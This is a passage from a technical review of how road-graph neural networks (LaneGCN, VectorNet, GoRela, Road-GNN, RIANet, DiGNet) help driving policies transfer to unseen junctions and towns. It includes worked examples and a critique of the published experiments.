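1. Each neighbour j sends node i a message, mᵢⱼ = ψ(hᵢ, hⱼ), where ψ is a small learned network.
2. Node i combines the messages into one, mᵢ, by an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum, an average or a maximum.
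3. Node i computes its new features, hᵢ′ = φ(hᵢ, mᵢ), where φ is another small learned network.

LaneGCN, the network that Liang and colleagues built for lane graphs, uses a simple version with separate weights for each type of link:

Y = XW₀ + A_pre X W_pre + A_suc X W_suc + A_left X W_left + A_right X W_right.

X has one row of features for each node, Y has the updated rows, and each W is a matrix of learned weights. Multiplying by A_suc adds up the features of each node's successors, and the other adjacency matrices do the same for their own link types.

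For a worked example, give each piece of the T-junction a single feature, the number of stationary cars on it. Two cars are waiting in the side street (piece 6) and one in the left lane beyond the junction (piece 5). With one feature, each W is a single number. Suppose the weights are 1 for the node itself, 0.5 for successors, 0.1 for predecessors, 0.2 for left neighbours and 0.3 for right neighbours. One round gives:

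| Piece | Before | Calculation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0) + 0.2 × 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 + 0.1 × 0 | 2.0 |

The value for the right turn (piece 4) now reflects the queue in the side street, but the value for piece 1, where the approaching car is, does not. A second round with the same weights gives piece 1 a value of 0.5 × (0.2 + 1.0) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. Information moves one link further with each round. A real network has many features per node (128 in LaneGCN), learns the weights from data and also applies non-linear steps between rounds.

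A car on a fast road passes many short pieces in a few seconds, so information that moves one link per round needs many rounds to cover that distance. LaneGCN therefore also uses powers of the successor and predecessor matrices. The square of A_suc links each piece to the pieces two steps ahead. In the T-junction it has a 1 in row 1 at column 6, so information about the queue in the side street reaches piece 1 in one round. LaneGCN uses steps of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pieces.

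### VectorNet and LaneGCN

The two networks that established this approach in 2020 predict where other vehicles will go. Neither drives a car, so their results show only how well a network can use the road's shape and links.

VectorNet cuts lane boundaries, crossings and the past paths of vehicles into short arrows, which replace the top-view image. It records each arrow's start, end and attributes, such as a speed limit or a time. The network passes messages between arrows that belong to the same line and condenses each line into one list of features. It then passes messages between all the lines. During training, the network must also reconstruct the features of lines hidden from it, so it learns how roads and traffic usually fit together.

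On Argoverse, a public dataset of recorded traffic, VectorNet's average error after three seconds was 3.67 metres, compared with 4.49 for the best image network that Gao, Sun and colleagues tried. VectorNet had 72,000 parameters, while the image network had 246,000. But on the researchers' in-house data, both had an error of 1.00 metre. The researchers suggest that this dataset contains many stationary vehicles, which are easy for either network to predict, while the cases in Argoverse were chosen for being interesting.

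LaneGCN keeps the links between lanes that exist on the road, whereas VectorNet connects every line to every other. Each node in LaneGCN is a segment of a lane's centre line rather than a whole line. The model passes information from vehicles to lanes, along the lanes, from lanes back to vehicles, and finally between vehicles. On the Argoverse test set, its most likely prediction of a vehicle's position three seconds ahead was off by 3.78 metres on average, compared with 4.01 metres for VectorNet.

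We can learn more about the links from Liang and colleagues' experiments, which removed parts of LaneGCN. The error was 3.52 metres when vehicles only received information from nearby lanes, and 3.05 metres when vehicles could also send information to the lanes and the lanes could pass it on. In the same arrangement, plain graph convolution, which treats all links alike, had an error of 3.93 metres. LaneGCN's improvement over it comes from the combination of separate weights for link types, longer steps along the lane, and shortcut connections that make training easier.

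Argoverse's training and test recordings come from different parts of Pittsburgh and Miami, so these scores measure performance in new locations within known cities. But Liang and colleagues did not report scores on familiar streets, so the generalisation gap is unknown. A follow-up, *LaneRCNN* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2021), gives each vehicle its own small lane graph and passes messages between these graphs through a shared one.

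### Attention as a graph with every link

VectorNet's second stage uses self-attention, the operation at the centre of the transformer, a type of network now common in planners as well as language models. In self-attention, each item computes a score for every item and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then takes the weighted sum of their features:

hᵢ′ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ V hⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(Qhᵢ · Khⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Qhᵢ · Khₖ),

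where Q, K and V are learned matrices. If the items are pieces of lane, the weighted features V hⱼ are messages and the sum combines them. Joshi shows that this is a graph neural network on a graph that links every node to every other, and *X-LogSMask* (2026) proves the same for a standard transformer layer. Limiting the sums to an item's neighbours turns the formula into graph attention, an established type of graph neural network.

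The table lists 12 directed links for the T-junction. Full attention uses all 30 ordered pairs of different pieces, and each piece also attends to itself. Suppose piece 1's attention scores are 2 for the right turn (piece 4), 1 for the lane straight on (piece 3) and 0 for its left neighbour (piece 2). If piece 1 attends only to these three, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Full attention also scores pieces 1, 5 and 6. If each of those scores is −5, these three pieces together receive only 0.2% of the weight, and the other weights hardly change. A transformer can therefore learn to behave almost as if it had the road's links, but it has to learn which pieces to ignore.

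Joshi argues for transformers because they can relate distant items without relying on links chosen in advance. A missing or wrong link in a road graph can block information that the policy needs, while full attention doesn't have this bottleneck. Transformers also run much faster on current chips, which are built for large blocks of regular arithmetic. The argument for including road links is that the network doesn't have to discover them in training, so it may make fewer mistakes about which lanes matter when data is limited.

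The two approaches can be combined by giving a transformer information about the graph as extra features, or by allowing attention only along certain links. This makes "graph policy" harder to define. A fair test of the effect of the road's links must compare two networks that receive the same lane pieces, one with the links and one without. Comparing a road graph with camera images would not isolate that effect, because it would also change how much the policy has to perceive.

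### What should carry over to a new junction

Graph networks have three properties that could help with transfer. They accept any number of nodes, their output does not depend on the order of the nodes, and they can use relative coordinates, which can give a junction the same features regardless of its position or orientation.

A graph network can take any number of nodes because its weights belong to the types of link. The five weights in the T-junction example would also work on a city with 60,000 pieces. An ordinary network built to take the 24 coordinates of six pieces has no input for a seventh. Designers usually handle this by setting a maximum, such as the 200 pieces of road in Wang, Rahmani and colleagues' policy, and leaving unused places empty.

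A network that can take a new junction as input may still handle it badly. Suppose no piece in the training data had more than two successors, and the policy reaches one with five. If each successor has a feature of 1, the example's weights give a sum of 2.5, while the largest sum in training was 1.0. The later parts of the network then receive a value outside the range they were trained on. Averaging the messages would keep the value in range, but the network could no longer distinguish two queues from five.

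The order of the nodes has no effect because a sum is the same in any order. Piece 1 gets the same message whether the software lists piece 3 or piece 4 first. Hart and Knoll's motorway experiment shows how this can help, although it concerns the order of vehicles rather than lanes. They added noise to the measured distances, which changed the order in which the policy received the nearby vehicles. The success rate of an ordinary network, which receives the three nearest vehicles sorted by distance, fell from 81.0% to 70.0%, while the graph network's rate fell from 81.6% to 80.4%. With 100 test scenes per condition, chance could account for some of the difference.

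Relative coordinates need more care. Cui and colleagues describe each linked pair of nodes by five quantities. Let cᵢ be the centre of piece i and uᵢ an arrow of length 1 in its driving direction, and let v = cᵢ − cⱼ. Then

- d = |v|, the distance between the centres,
- sin α = uᵢ × uⱼ and cos α = uᵢ · uⱼ, where α is the angle between the two driving directions,
- sin β = (v × uⱼ)/d and cos β = (v · uⱼ)/d, where β is the angle between v and the driving direction of piece j.

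Here (a, b) × (p, q) means aq − bp, and (a, b) · (p, q) means ap + bq.

In this example, i is piece 1 and j is piece 6, the side street. The table below gives the five quantities for the original junction and for two altered versions. In the "moved and turned" version, the whole junction is rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise, then moved 100 metres east and 50 metres north. In the mirrored version, the side street leaves to the north, as at the matching junction in a country where people drive on the left.

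| | Original | Moved and turned | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of piece 1 | (5, 0) | (100, 55) | (5, 0) |
| Direction of piece 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Centre of piece 6 | (17, −16) | (116, 67) | (17, 16) |
| Direction of piece 6 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| v | (−12, 16) | (−16, −12) | (−12, −16) |
| d | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| sin α, cos α | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| sin β, cos β | 0.6, −0.8 | 0.6, −0.8 | −0.6, −0.8 |

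Moving and turning the junction changes both centres and both directions but none of the five quantities. This is true for any angle of rotation, because rotation preserves lengths and the angles between arrows. A network that receives only these quantities, plus features such as lane width, must give the same output for the original junction and the moved one.

A road graph does not automatically have this invariance. The default node features in CommonRoad-Geometric include each lanelet's position and orientation on the map, which differ between the first two columns of the table. A policy trained with those features could still learn to recognise a place, so a developer who wants transfer should leave them out.

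LaneGCN and VectorNet reach a similar result by measuring all coordinates from the vehicle whose path they predict, with one axis along its heading. A policy that controls a single car can do the same, but if that car turns by 10° within its lane, the coordinates of every piece of road change. With relative coordinates, the turn changes the links between the car and the road but not the links between lane pieces. Relative coordinates might therefore help in closed loop, where a small rotation at the entry to a junction has made several camera models fail, though nobody seems to have tested this.

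Cui and colleagues tested open-loop prediction on Argoverse 2 scenes rotated around the self-driving car by up to 360°. The error of their network, GoRela, stayed almost constant, while the errors of four older networks varied much more. When they replaced GoRela's relative links with ordinary coordinates at the nodes, its error rose by 30%, although the replacement network was also simpler. GoRela trained on 20,000 examples did better than the older networks they tested, which were trained on ten times as many. They attribute this to GoRela not having to learn the same junction again from every angle. They did not test on a city held out from training.

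### Mirrored junctions and other limits

The mirrored column of the table shows that the encoding is not invariant to reflection. Both sines change sign, so the network may receive values that never appeared in training. The links also change, with the second lane becoming the right neighbour of piece 1 instead of the left. In the message-passing example, piece 3 received 0.2 from the queue beside it through the weight for left neighbours. In the mirrored junction it would receive 0.3 through the weight for right neighbours, although the traffic situation is the same.

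A developer can mirror the graph before passing it to the policy, by reversing the plus and minus signs and swapping the left and right links, and then mirror the planned path back. This is better than making the network ignore the signs, which would leave it unable to tell a left turn from a right turn. Mirroring is easier with a graph than with a camera image. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) found that a camera network trained only on mirrored images steered even more erratically on left-hand roads than one trained on the originals, partly because mirroring also reverses the road signs. Training on mirrored images first and then on real left-hand driving gave the lowest error.

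Even perfect mirroring might not help much, given how little the Boston policy gained from a mirrored map of Singapore.

Relative coordinates also give two junctions the same numbers only if the junctions have the same geometry. If the side street left at 60° instead of 90°, sin α would be −0.87 instead of −1 and cos α would be 0.5 instead of 0. The policy would have to generalise from one set of numbers to the other, and how well it did so would depend on the angles in its training data.

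### Turning road distances into coordinates

*Learning Isometric Embeddings of Road Networks using Multidimensional Scaling* (Climent Pardo, 2025) proposes a different use of the graph. Straight-line distance on a map is a poor guide to whether two vehicles will meet. Two cars on opposite arms of a U-shaped road may be 20 metres apart across the grass but 200 metres apart by road. The paper proposes giving each piece of road new coordinates, so that the straight-line distances between them match the distances or travel times along the road. A planner would receive these coordinates instead of map positions.

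Multidimensional scaling is a family of methods for finding such coordinates. Let dᵢⱼ be the shortest distance by road between nodes i and j, and Xᵢ the new coordinates of node i. The method looks for the coordinates that minimise a quantity called stress:

stress(X) = Σ wᵢⱼ (dᵢⱼ − |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|)², with wᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ^(−α).

The sum runs over all pairs of nodes. The exponent α (unrelated to the angle above) sets how much weight long distances get. With the common choice α = 2, each error is measured as a fraction of the true distance.

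Suppose a crossroads has four arms, each 50 metres long, with a node at the outer end of each arm. Driving from any node to any other takes 100 metres, so all six distances are equal. No four points on a flat surface can all be the same distance apart. On the real map, neighbouring nodes are 70.7 metres apart in a straight line, which is 29.3% less than the driving distance, while opposite nodes are 100 metres apart. Counting each pair once, the stress is 4 × 0.293² = 0.343.

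A larger square fits better. If its sides measure 85.4 metres, neighbouring ends are 14.6% too close together and opposite ends, at 120.7 metres, are 20.7% too far apart. The stress is 4 × 0.146² + 2 × 0.207² = 0.172, which is half the value for the real map and the lowest possible for any square. In three dimensions the fit is perfect, because the corners of a regular tetrahedron are all the same distance apart.

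Adding the middle of the crossroads as a fifth node makes a perfect fit impossible in flat space, however many dimensions it has. The ends are 100 metres apart and the middle is 50 metres from each, so the middle would have to lie halfway between every pair of ends at once. Curved spaces can fit branching networks better, and Climent Pardo's demonstrations use a space whose curvature the computer adjusts along with the coordinates.

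The new coordinates ignore some differences that do not affect the route. If a side road reaches the junction from a different angle but takes the same time to drive, its coordinates stay the same. Climent Pardo sees this as the main advantage, since a policy would not have to learn each variant separately. Mirroring a junction also leaves its road distances unchanged, so the method covers left-hand traffic in a way that GoRela's coordinates do not.

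The loss of detail is also a weakness. A car has to steer through the bend that the coordinates leave out and know whether it goes left or right, so a planner would still need the road's actual shape from another input. Ordinary coordinates also can't represent one-way streets, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions. In the T-junction, the drive from the middle of piece 1 to the middle of piece 6 is 23.9 metres, but there is no route back. Climent Pardo mentions methods for asymmetric distances, such as giving backward distances a negative sign, but does not try them on a road.

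The paper contains no driving experiment, and Climent Pardo trained no driving policy on the coordinates it computes. It shows how two CommonRoad junctions become graphs, but it computes coordinates only for a small tree and a pentagon. Its comparisons of methods for minimising stress come from earlier work on general collections of graphs. Climent Pardo leaves vehicles and traffic rules to future work.

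## Does a road graph make driving transfer better?

A road graph can describe a new junction using features that a network was trained on, but this is useful only if the network then drives better there. Published experiments suggest a modest benefit, but they are inconclusive because most of them either compare a policy that is given the road layout with one that isn't, or change several other things along with the graph.

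The argument for road graphs has four premises:

1. Policies fail in new places largely because the road layout is new.
2. A graph can describe every layout in the same vocabulary of lane pieces and links.
3. A network trained on such graphs learns local rules, such as how to approach a merging lane, that also hold elsewhere.
4. A correct graph is available in the new place.

Each premise can be partly true, and the fractions multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that layout causes 40% of the extra failures in a new city, that a graph network avoids half of those, and that the graph is correct in 80% of places. Then the graph prevents 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16% of the extra failures, and the Boston policy that lost 13.5 percentage points of success in Singapore would regain about 2. Nobody seems to have measured the real fractions. The experiments on the first three premises used a correct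 graph, so they didn't test the fourth.

### Three premises and their weak points

The best evidence that layout matters comes from an experiment on traffic prediction that changed only the shape of the road, apart from slowing vehicles where a bend required it. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) bent the road ahead of the vehicle in recorded scenes from Argoverse. They moved each point (x, y), with x measured forwards, to (x, y + f(x − 5)), where f is zero until the bend begins. In one example, f(x) = 6(1 − cos(2π × 0.017x)), which shifts a straight road 12 metres to the side over about 29 metres and then back. They capped the vehicle's speed at √(μgR), the fastest it could take the tightest bend, where μ = 0.7 is the friction coefficient, g is gravitational acceleration and R is the bend's radius. For a 20-metre radius,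 the cap is about 42 km/h.

For each scene, Bahari and colleagues searched for the bend in the road that pushed the most predicted points off it. LaneGCN, the lane-graph network, predicted a path that left the road in 1% of the original scenes and 66% of the scenes after the search. A simple rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane never left the road, so the bent roads were drivable. Because the search looks for the worst case, 66% is not an estimate of the failure rate in an ordinary new city. The researchers also looked for real streets that resembled the bent roads, and LaneGCN failed on some of them, including one in New York.

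PlanT 2.0 provides the closest evidence on driving itself. Its driving score fell by more than half when Town 13 was missing from its training data, although less varied data may explain part of the drop.

However, policies also fail when the layout stays the same. In Fail2Drive, which pairs routes on the same road, Gerstenecker and colleagues found that a planner given true object positions still lost 25% of its combined score. A road graph would not have identified a wall as an obstacle. A better training method can also shrink the gap without changing how the road is described. *InDRiVE* (2025) compares three ways of training a policy to explore CARLA before it has a driving task. Average success fell by only 2.5 percentage points from Town 1 to the unseen Town 2 with one method, and by 12.8 and 14.0 points with the others. The two towns have similar roads, however, so this result is only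 weak evidence about unfamiliar layouts.

The claim that graphs offer a common way to describe roads is easier to defend. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that drawing a map as an image loses geometric detail, whereas a lane graph keeps the links between lanes.

A road graph can describe different places in the same terms and still leave out things that matter. *GoIRL* (2025), a method for predicting traffic, applies LaneGCN's operations to a lane graph but adds a second graph of points spread over the drivable area, because that area contains information the lanes don't. It then converts both graphs into a grid, the format its learning method needs. Neither graph includes local customs such as the Pittsburgh left.

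The premise about local rules is the most doubtful of the three. When Bahari and colleagues bent a road, they changed the coordinates of its pieces but kept all the links between them. LaneGCN still failed about as often as WIMP (63%), a predictor that uses attention to read the road, though less often than DATF (82%), a third type of network. The comparison is slightly unfair to LaneGCN, because the researchers judged it by its most probable path and the other two by whichever of their paths came closest to the truth. Even so, having the links was not enough for LaneGCN to follow unusually sharp bends reliably. Further training on bent roads cut its rate of off-road predictions by about 30%, so varied examples partly made up for what the graph lacked.

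### Road-GNN on unseen roundabouts

The most direct driving test of the argument is *Road Graphical Neural Networks for Autonomous Roundabout Driving* (2021), in which Ha, Lee and colleagues collected satellite images of 30 roundabouts. They drew the possible paths on each image by hand and placed graph nodes at regular intervals along them. They then rebuilt the roads in a 3D simulator, with eight vehicles on each roundabout, including the one under test.

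The Road-GNN network receives the 64 road-graph nodes nearest to the car. The node closest to each vehicle holds that vehicle's position and velocity relative to the direction of the road there. The network performs three rounds of message passing, and then a memory component (an LSTM) combines the last ten observations. The policy chooses only a target speed. Six times a second, it selects 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 metres per second.

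The researchers used reinforcement learning for training. A car gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 for every time step before that, so a car that arrived after 25 steps scored 0.75. In each experiment, the researchers trained on six roundabouts and tested on three others. They trained each learned method with three random seeds and ran 100 test drives per seed.

In another test, two of the other vehicles aimed for 12 metres per second instead of 9 and did not try to avoid collisions. The policies had not trained with such drivers.

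| Method | Mean speed (m/s) | Reward | Collision rate with aggressive drivers | Reward with aggressive drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random target speed | 3.0 | 0.407 | 48.3% | 0.031 |
| Hand-written controller | 5.5 | 0.727 | 19.3% | 0.488 |
| Plain network | 5.0 | 0.582 | 18.0% | 0.395 |
| Plain network with memory | 4.6 | 0.557 | 33.0% | 0.225 |
| Image network | 4.7 | 0.641 | 22.3% | 0.436 |
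| Road-GNN | 5.8 | 0.743 | 13.3% | 0.602 |
| Road-GNN without memory | 5.5 | 0.710 | not tested | not tested |

Road-GNN had the best result in every column. It also did best in a test of 20 drives on each of eight maps with different traffic densities. Ha and colleagues conclude that what the policy learned on the training roundabouts transfers easily to new ones.

The design doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The two plain networks received the vehicles' positions and velocities but no information about the road. Their low scores suggest that a policy needs this information, which could also come from an image or a list of lanes.

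The image network is a fairer comparison because its input showed the road lines. The input also showed where each vehicle had been, but the network had to work out speeds from those positions, whereas Road-GNN received speeds as numbers. The image network also had 11.5 million parameters to fit on six roundabouts, compared with about 100,000 for Road-GNN. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap of 0.10 in reward.

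Other software also did much of the driving. A path planner found the shortest route through the graph, and a conventional controller steered along it. A collision-avoidance system estimated where each vehicle was heading and braked if it predicted a crash. The policy therefore could not make one of the most common mistakes of the Boston and Singapore policies, which is steering off the road.

The hand-written controller always aimed for 9 metres per second, the same speed as the surrounding traffic, and left everything else to the shared software. Road-GNN scored only 0.016 higher, which is equivalent to 1.6 time steps if both reached the goal equally often, so there was little left to learn. Road-GNN could also choose 12 metres per second. Without its memory component, it scored below the hand-written controller but still above the image network.

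The collision rates are more encouraging. They are consistent with 300 drives per method, as in the main experiment, which would mean 40 collisions for Road-GNN, 54 for the plain network and 67 for the image network. If the drives were independent, chance could explain the difference between 40 and 54 but probably not the one between 40 and 67. However, the drives were not fully independent, because they came from only three training runs and, if the test maps were also the same, three roundabouts.

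The larger problem is that Ha and colleagues report no separate scores for the training roundabouts, so the generalisation gap is unknown and we can't tell whether the graph improved transfer. If Road-GNN scored 0.80 on those roundabouts and the image network 0.70, their gaps would be 0.057 and 0.059, and the graph would have improved driving on both training and unseen roundabouts without improving transfer. If both scored 0.75, the gaps would be 0.007 and 0.109, and the graph would have removed almost all of the drop in score on unseen roundabouts.

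Road-GNN's input also lacks some of the invariance that makes graphs attractive. Road-GNN measures vehicles relative to the road but links along the map's axes, so rotating a roundabout changes the measurements of every link. This may do little harm on roundabouts, where links already point in every direction. It could matter more the first time a policy drives through a crossroads, but the study tested only roundabouts.

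### Removing the graph in an unseen town

*RIANet*, a later system from the same group, comes closer to isolating the effect of the road graph. Ha, Oh and colleagues used an attention network to combine the graph with a camera image, a laser scan, detected objects and the car's current speed. The network plans a short path, which sets the car's speed. They trained it by behaviour cloning in six CARLA towns and tested it in a seventh, Town 5, on ten short routes of 100–500 metres and ten long routes of 1–2 kilometres. They then trained a version without the graph features.

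| Measure | Short routes: with graph | Short routes: without | Long routes: with graph | Long routes: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 87.5 | 84.2 | 44.7 | 39.7 |
| Route completed | 93.9% | 95.5% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Infractions per km | 6.3 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

With the graph, the car completed slightly less of each route but committed fewer infractions, and Ha and colleagues infer that it drove more cautiously. Its driving score rose by 3.3 points on short routes and 5.1 on long ones.

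This is the best available evidence that road-graph features help in an unseen town, but it is weak because the researchers trained the version without the graph only once. The full system's figures match those in their main comparison, which average five training runs with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. A single unusual run could account for much of the difference.

In both versions of the test, the car also steered along a path planned on the full road graph, which may have hidden some of the graph's benefit. But the features that the researchers removed marked junctions and the nodes on the planned route, as well as describing the road's shape and links. A list of lane pieces with the same marks but no links might have worked equally well.

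Removing the detected objects or the laser scan had about the same effect as removing the graph, giving scores on short routes of 81.7 and 82.8 respectively. Removing the summary of the whole camera image lowered the score much further, to 60.7. The graph also does not explain most of RIANet's advantage over TransFuser, the camera-and-laser system. With the same steering method as RIANet, TransFuser scored 67.0 on short routes, 17 points below RIANet without its graph.

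The paper gives no scores for the six training towns, so we can't tell whether the graph narrowed the gap between training and unseen towns or improved driving equally in both.

### Vehicle graphs with a picture of the road

Two systems from another group have scores in both familiar and unseen environments, but the nodes in their graphs represent road users. The systems receive the road itself as an image seen from above.

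In *DiGNet*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained driving networks by behaviour cloning on 7.6 hours of expert driving in four CARLA towns. They tested each network in those towns and in two unseen ones, Town 4 and Town 10, with 400 drives per town. A drive succeeded if the car reached its goal without a collision. The last column below is the average for the training towns minus the average for the unseen towns.

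| Network | Training towns (average) | Town 4 | Town 10 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS (front camera) | 40.4% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 31.7 |
| Plain network | 67.4% | 60.5% | 38.2% | 18.0 |
| Vehicle graph, equal weights | 71.5% | 68.5% | 55.2% | 9.6 |
| Vehicle graph, weights by distance | 73.9% | 64.0% | 62.5% | 10.7 |
| Vehicle graph, learned attention | 78.1% | 71.0% | 68.0% | 8.6 |
| DiGNet (attention and road image) | 78.4% | 72.8% | 67.2% | 8.4 |
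| DiGNet with direct control | 72.3% | 67.5% | 49.0% | 14.1 |

The networks that treated traffic as a graph had about half the gap of the plain network, and they also did better in the training towns. This is decent evidence that a graph of vehicles helps a policy transfer between these towns.

The attention network without the road image did nearly as well in the unseen towns as the full DiGNet, which includes it. This weakens the claim that policies need a richer description of the layout. But even without the image, the network received the next 30 metres of its own route, as 75 points spaced 0.4 metres apart, and a signal for whether it could cross the lane marking on each side. Perhaps a policy given its own route gains little from the rest of the layout, at least in CARLA's towns.

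The form of DiGNet's output mattered more than the road image. DiGNet normally outputs a target speed and direction, which a conventional controller converts into steering, throttle and brake. When the network had to output those three commands directly, its success in Town 10 fell from 67.2% to 49.0%. A comparison between a graph policy and an image policy is therefore fair only if both produce the same kind of output.

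In *DQ-GAT*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept the combination of vehicle graph and road image but switched to reinforcement learning. They trained the policy in four situations at T-junctions and crossroads without traffic lights, then tested it at a five-way junction and a roundabout. As in Road-GNN, the policy controlled only the speed. The baselines included a rule-based driver that waits for a safe gap and a policy trained to imitate cautious human driving. They measured each success rate on a new layout over 300 drives.

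| Driver | Traffic | Four training situations (average) | Five-way junction | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQ-GAT | Regular | 99.3% | 99.7% | 87.3% |
| Rule-based driver | Regular | 97.1% | 98.7% | 87.7% |
| Cautious cloned policy | Regular | 85.4% | 80.0% | 55.7% |
| DQ-GAT | Dense | 98.4% | 99.7% | 77.7% |
| Rule-based driver | Dense | 91.9% | 92.3% | 57.0% |
| Cautious cloned policy | Dense | 79.2% | 65.3% | 21.0% |

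DQ-GAT handled the unfamiliar five-way junction without difficulty, but at the roundabout its success rate fell by 12.0 points in regular traffic and 20.7 in dense traffic. The success rate of the rule-based driver, which had no training data to generalise from, also fell there, by 9.4 points in regular traffic and 34.9 in dense traffic. Much of DQ-GAT's loss therefore seems to reflect a harder task. Roundabout drives also took several times as long as the others, which left more time for a collision.

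DQ-GAT transferred well, but the experiments don't show why. The other learned models in this table relied on human demonstrations, while DQ-GAT used reinforcement learning, and that difference may explain why their performance fell more. Cai and colleagues also trained a network that received only an image of the scene. It earned less reward than DQ-GAT in training, but they didn't report how it drove on the new layouts. They also ran DQ-GAT on recordings of real German roundabouts, but they give only examples of its choices, not a success rate.

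### How the graph network is trained

In another experiment, Meyer and colleagues used a graph that includes lanes, with an encoder that passes information between vehicles only through those lanes. They built 1,000 simulated scenes on road networks from the Munich area and first trained the encoder to predict which parts of the car's path other vehicles would occupy over the next 2.4 seconds. A reinforcement-learning policy then used the encoder's 32-number summary to control the car's acceleration along a fixed path.

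This policy reached its goal in 72.9% of test drives, compared with 39.9% for a policy whose graph contained only vehicles. When Meyer and colleagues trained the lane-graph encoder through the driving reward alone, the rate was 49.0%. Pre-training with a simpler prediction method gave 54.0%.

Adding the lanes raised success by 9.1 points, and first learning to predict occupancy raised it by another 23.9. A lane graph seems more useful when the network has a good way to learn from it. Like Road-GNN's plain networks, the vehicle-only policy lacked information about the road, so the 9.1-point gain doesn't isolate the value of using a graph.

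It is also unclear how new the test roads were. The researchers put 90% of the scenes in the training set and 10% in the test set, but they don't report splitting them by place, so scenes from the same streets could be in both sets. Even a split by place would have tested only new districts of one metropolitan area.

A compressed image can help too. *Towards Learning Generalizable Driving Policies from Restricted Latent Representations* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to compress a top view of the road and traffic into 64 numbers and then reconstruct the view from them. A policy that used those numbers crashed 47% less often than one that used the full view, on a mix of roundabouts, junctions and motorway slip roads. The compression network had already trained on all these types of road, so this did not test unseen layouts. Still, Road-GNN's image network had no such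 pretraining, and a fair comparison would include some.

### Where extra lanes defeated a graph

The clearest test of whether local rules carry over comes from a system that manages whole junctions. *An Enhanced Graph Representation for Machine Learning Based Automatic Intersection Management* (Klimke, Gerigk and colleagues, 2022) trains a central controller that sets the acceleration of every vehicle at a junction without traffic lights. The nodes in its graph are vehicles, but the links depend on the road. A "same lane" link joins a vehicle to the one behind it, and a "crossing" link joins two vehicles whose paths conflict ahead. Each link also records a measure of distance and the direction from one vehicle to the other.

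They used four layouts:

- Small: a three-way junction.
- Medium: a four-way junction with one lane in each direction.
- Large: a four-way junction with separate left-turn lanes on the main road.
- Extra large: a four-way junction with separate left-turn lanes on both roads.

They trained one controller on each layout and tested it on all four, with 100 traffic scenarios for each of the 16 combinations.

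Controllers transferred to smaller junctions without extra collisions. Larger junctions contain all the relations between vehicles that occur at smaller ones, so training on a large junction also covers what a controller needs for a small one. The controller trained on the large junction also handled the extra-large one with almost no extra collisions. But the controller trained on the medium junction, where no lane splits in two, had many more collisions on both larger layouts. Klimke and colleagues suggest that the split caused the difficulty.

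All the junctions were built from the same two kinds of link, both already present in the medium layout, and only the way the links combined changed. A network can therefore process a new graph correctly and still fail to drive correctly. In this experiment, it could handle more lanes of a familiar kind but not the first split lane.

The information stored on the links also mattered. An earlier version of the controller stored distances at the nodes and left out the direction between vehicles. It had collisions in all 16 combinations, including on the layouts it was trained on. Better link features improved driving on both familiar and unfamiliar layouts, although the researchers changed the network at the same time.

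The study is limited evidence about ordinary driving. The controller knew every vehicle's position and route and could command all of them, whereas a self-driving car has to cope with drivers it can't control. The vehicles also followed fixed paths, so no controller had to learn to steer through an unfamiliar bend.

### A comparison that would settle it

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare graph, image and attention encoders for driving on the same held-out maps. Recent work with lane graphs, such as GoIRL, predicts how traffic will move rather than controlling a car. Tests of driving policies in unseen places tend to compare training methods, as InDRiVE does, or whole systems that differ in many ways. None of the seven models in Fail2Drive is a road-graph model. *TerraZero* reports that policies trained by self-play on varied scenarios transfer across cities and datasets,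 so any graph experiment would also have to train every encoder on the same scenarios.

A decisive experiment would give each policy the same lane pieces, with their shapes, directions and speed limits, along with the same vehicles and planned route. Only the encoder would differ:

- a graph network that receives the true links between lane pieces;
- the same graph network with the links shuffled at random, in training and testing;
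- an attention network that receives the lane pieces without links;
- an image network that receives a drawing of the same pieces, with lane direction included.

The policies would need the same training method, number of practice drives and kind of output, and a similar amount of tuning. They should control both steering and speed. If a collision-avoidance system stays on, the researchers should count how often it intervenes, because it could otherwise make a weak policy look safe.

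Each policy also needs a score on its training maps, to give the gap between its training and test scores. The benefit of links to transfer is the gap without them minus the gap with them. In DiGNet's results for vehicle graphs, the gap is 18.0 points for the plain network and 8.6 for the attention network, a benefit of 9.4 points from attention. Testing a rule-based driver and a policy trained on the test maps would show whether those maps are harder than the training maps.

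The number of test maps matters more than the number of drives on each. If the advantage of a graph varies between maps with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average advantage over three maps is 10/√3, or 5.8 points, however many times the car drives on each. With 30 maps, it is 1.8 points. Ha and colleagues could have come close to this with the roundabouts they already had, by holding out three at a time and repeating the experiment ten times.

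The test maps should also add one unfamiliar feature at a time, such as a split lane or a sharper bend. If the policy with shuffled links does as well as the one with true links, the benefit comes from the list of lanes rather than the connections between them. Developers could then use an ordinary transformer without building the graph.

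## Getting the road graph in a place that has not been mapped

All the driving experiments with road graphs gave the policy a correct graph. On an unmapped street, the car has to get the graph from another source, either an ordinary navigation map or its own sensors. Both can leave out lanes or links that the policy needs.

### Three sources of road layout

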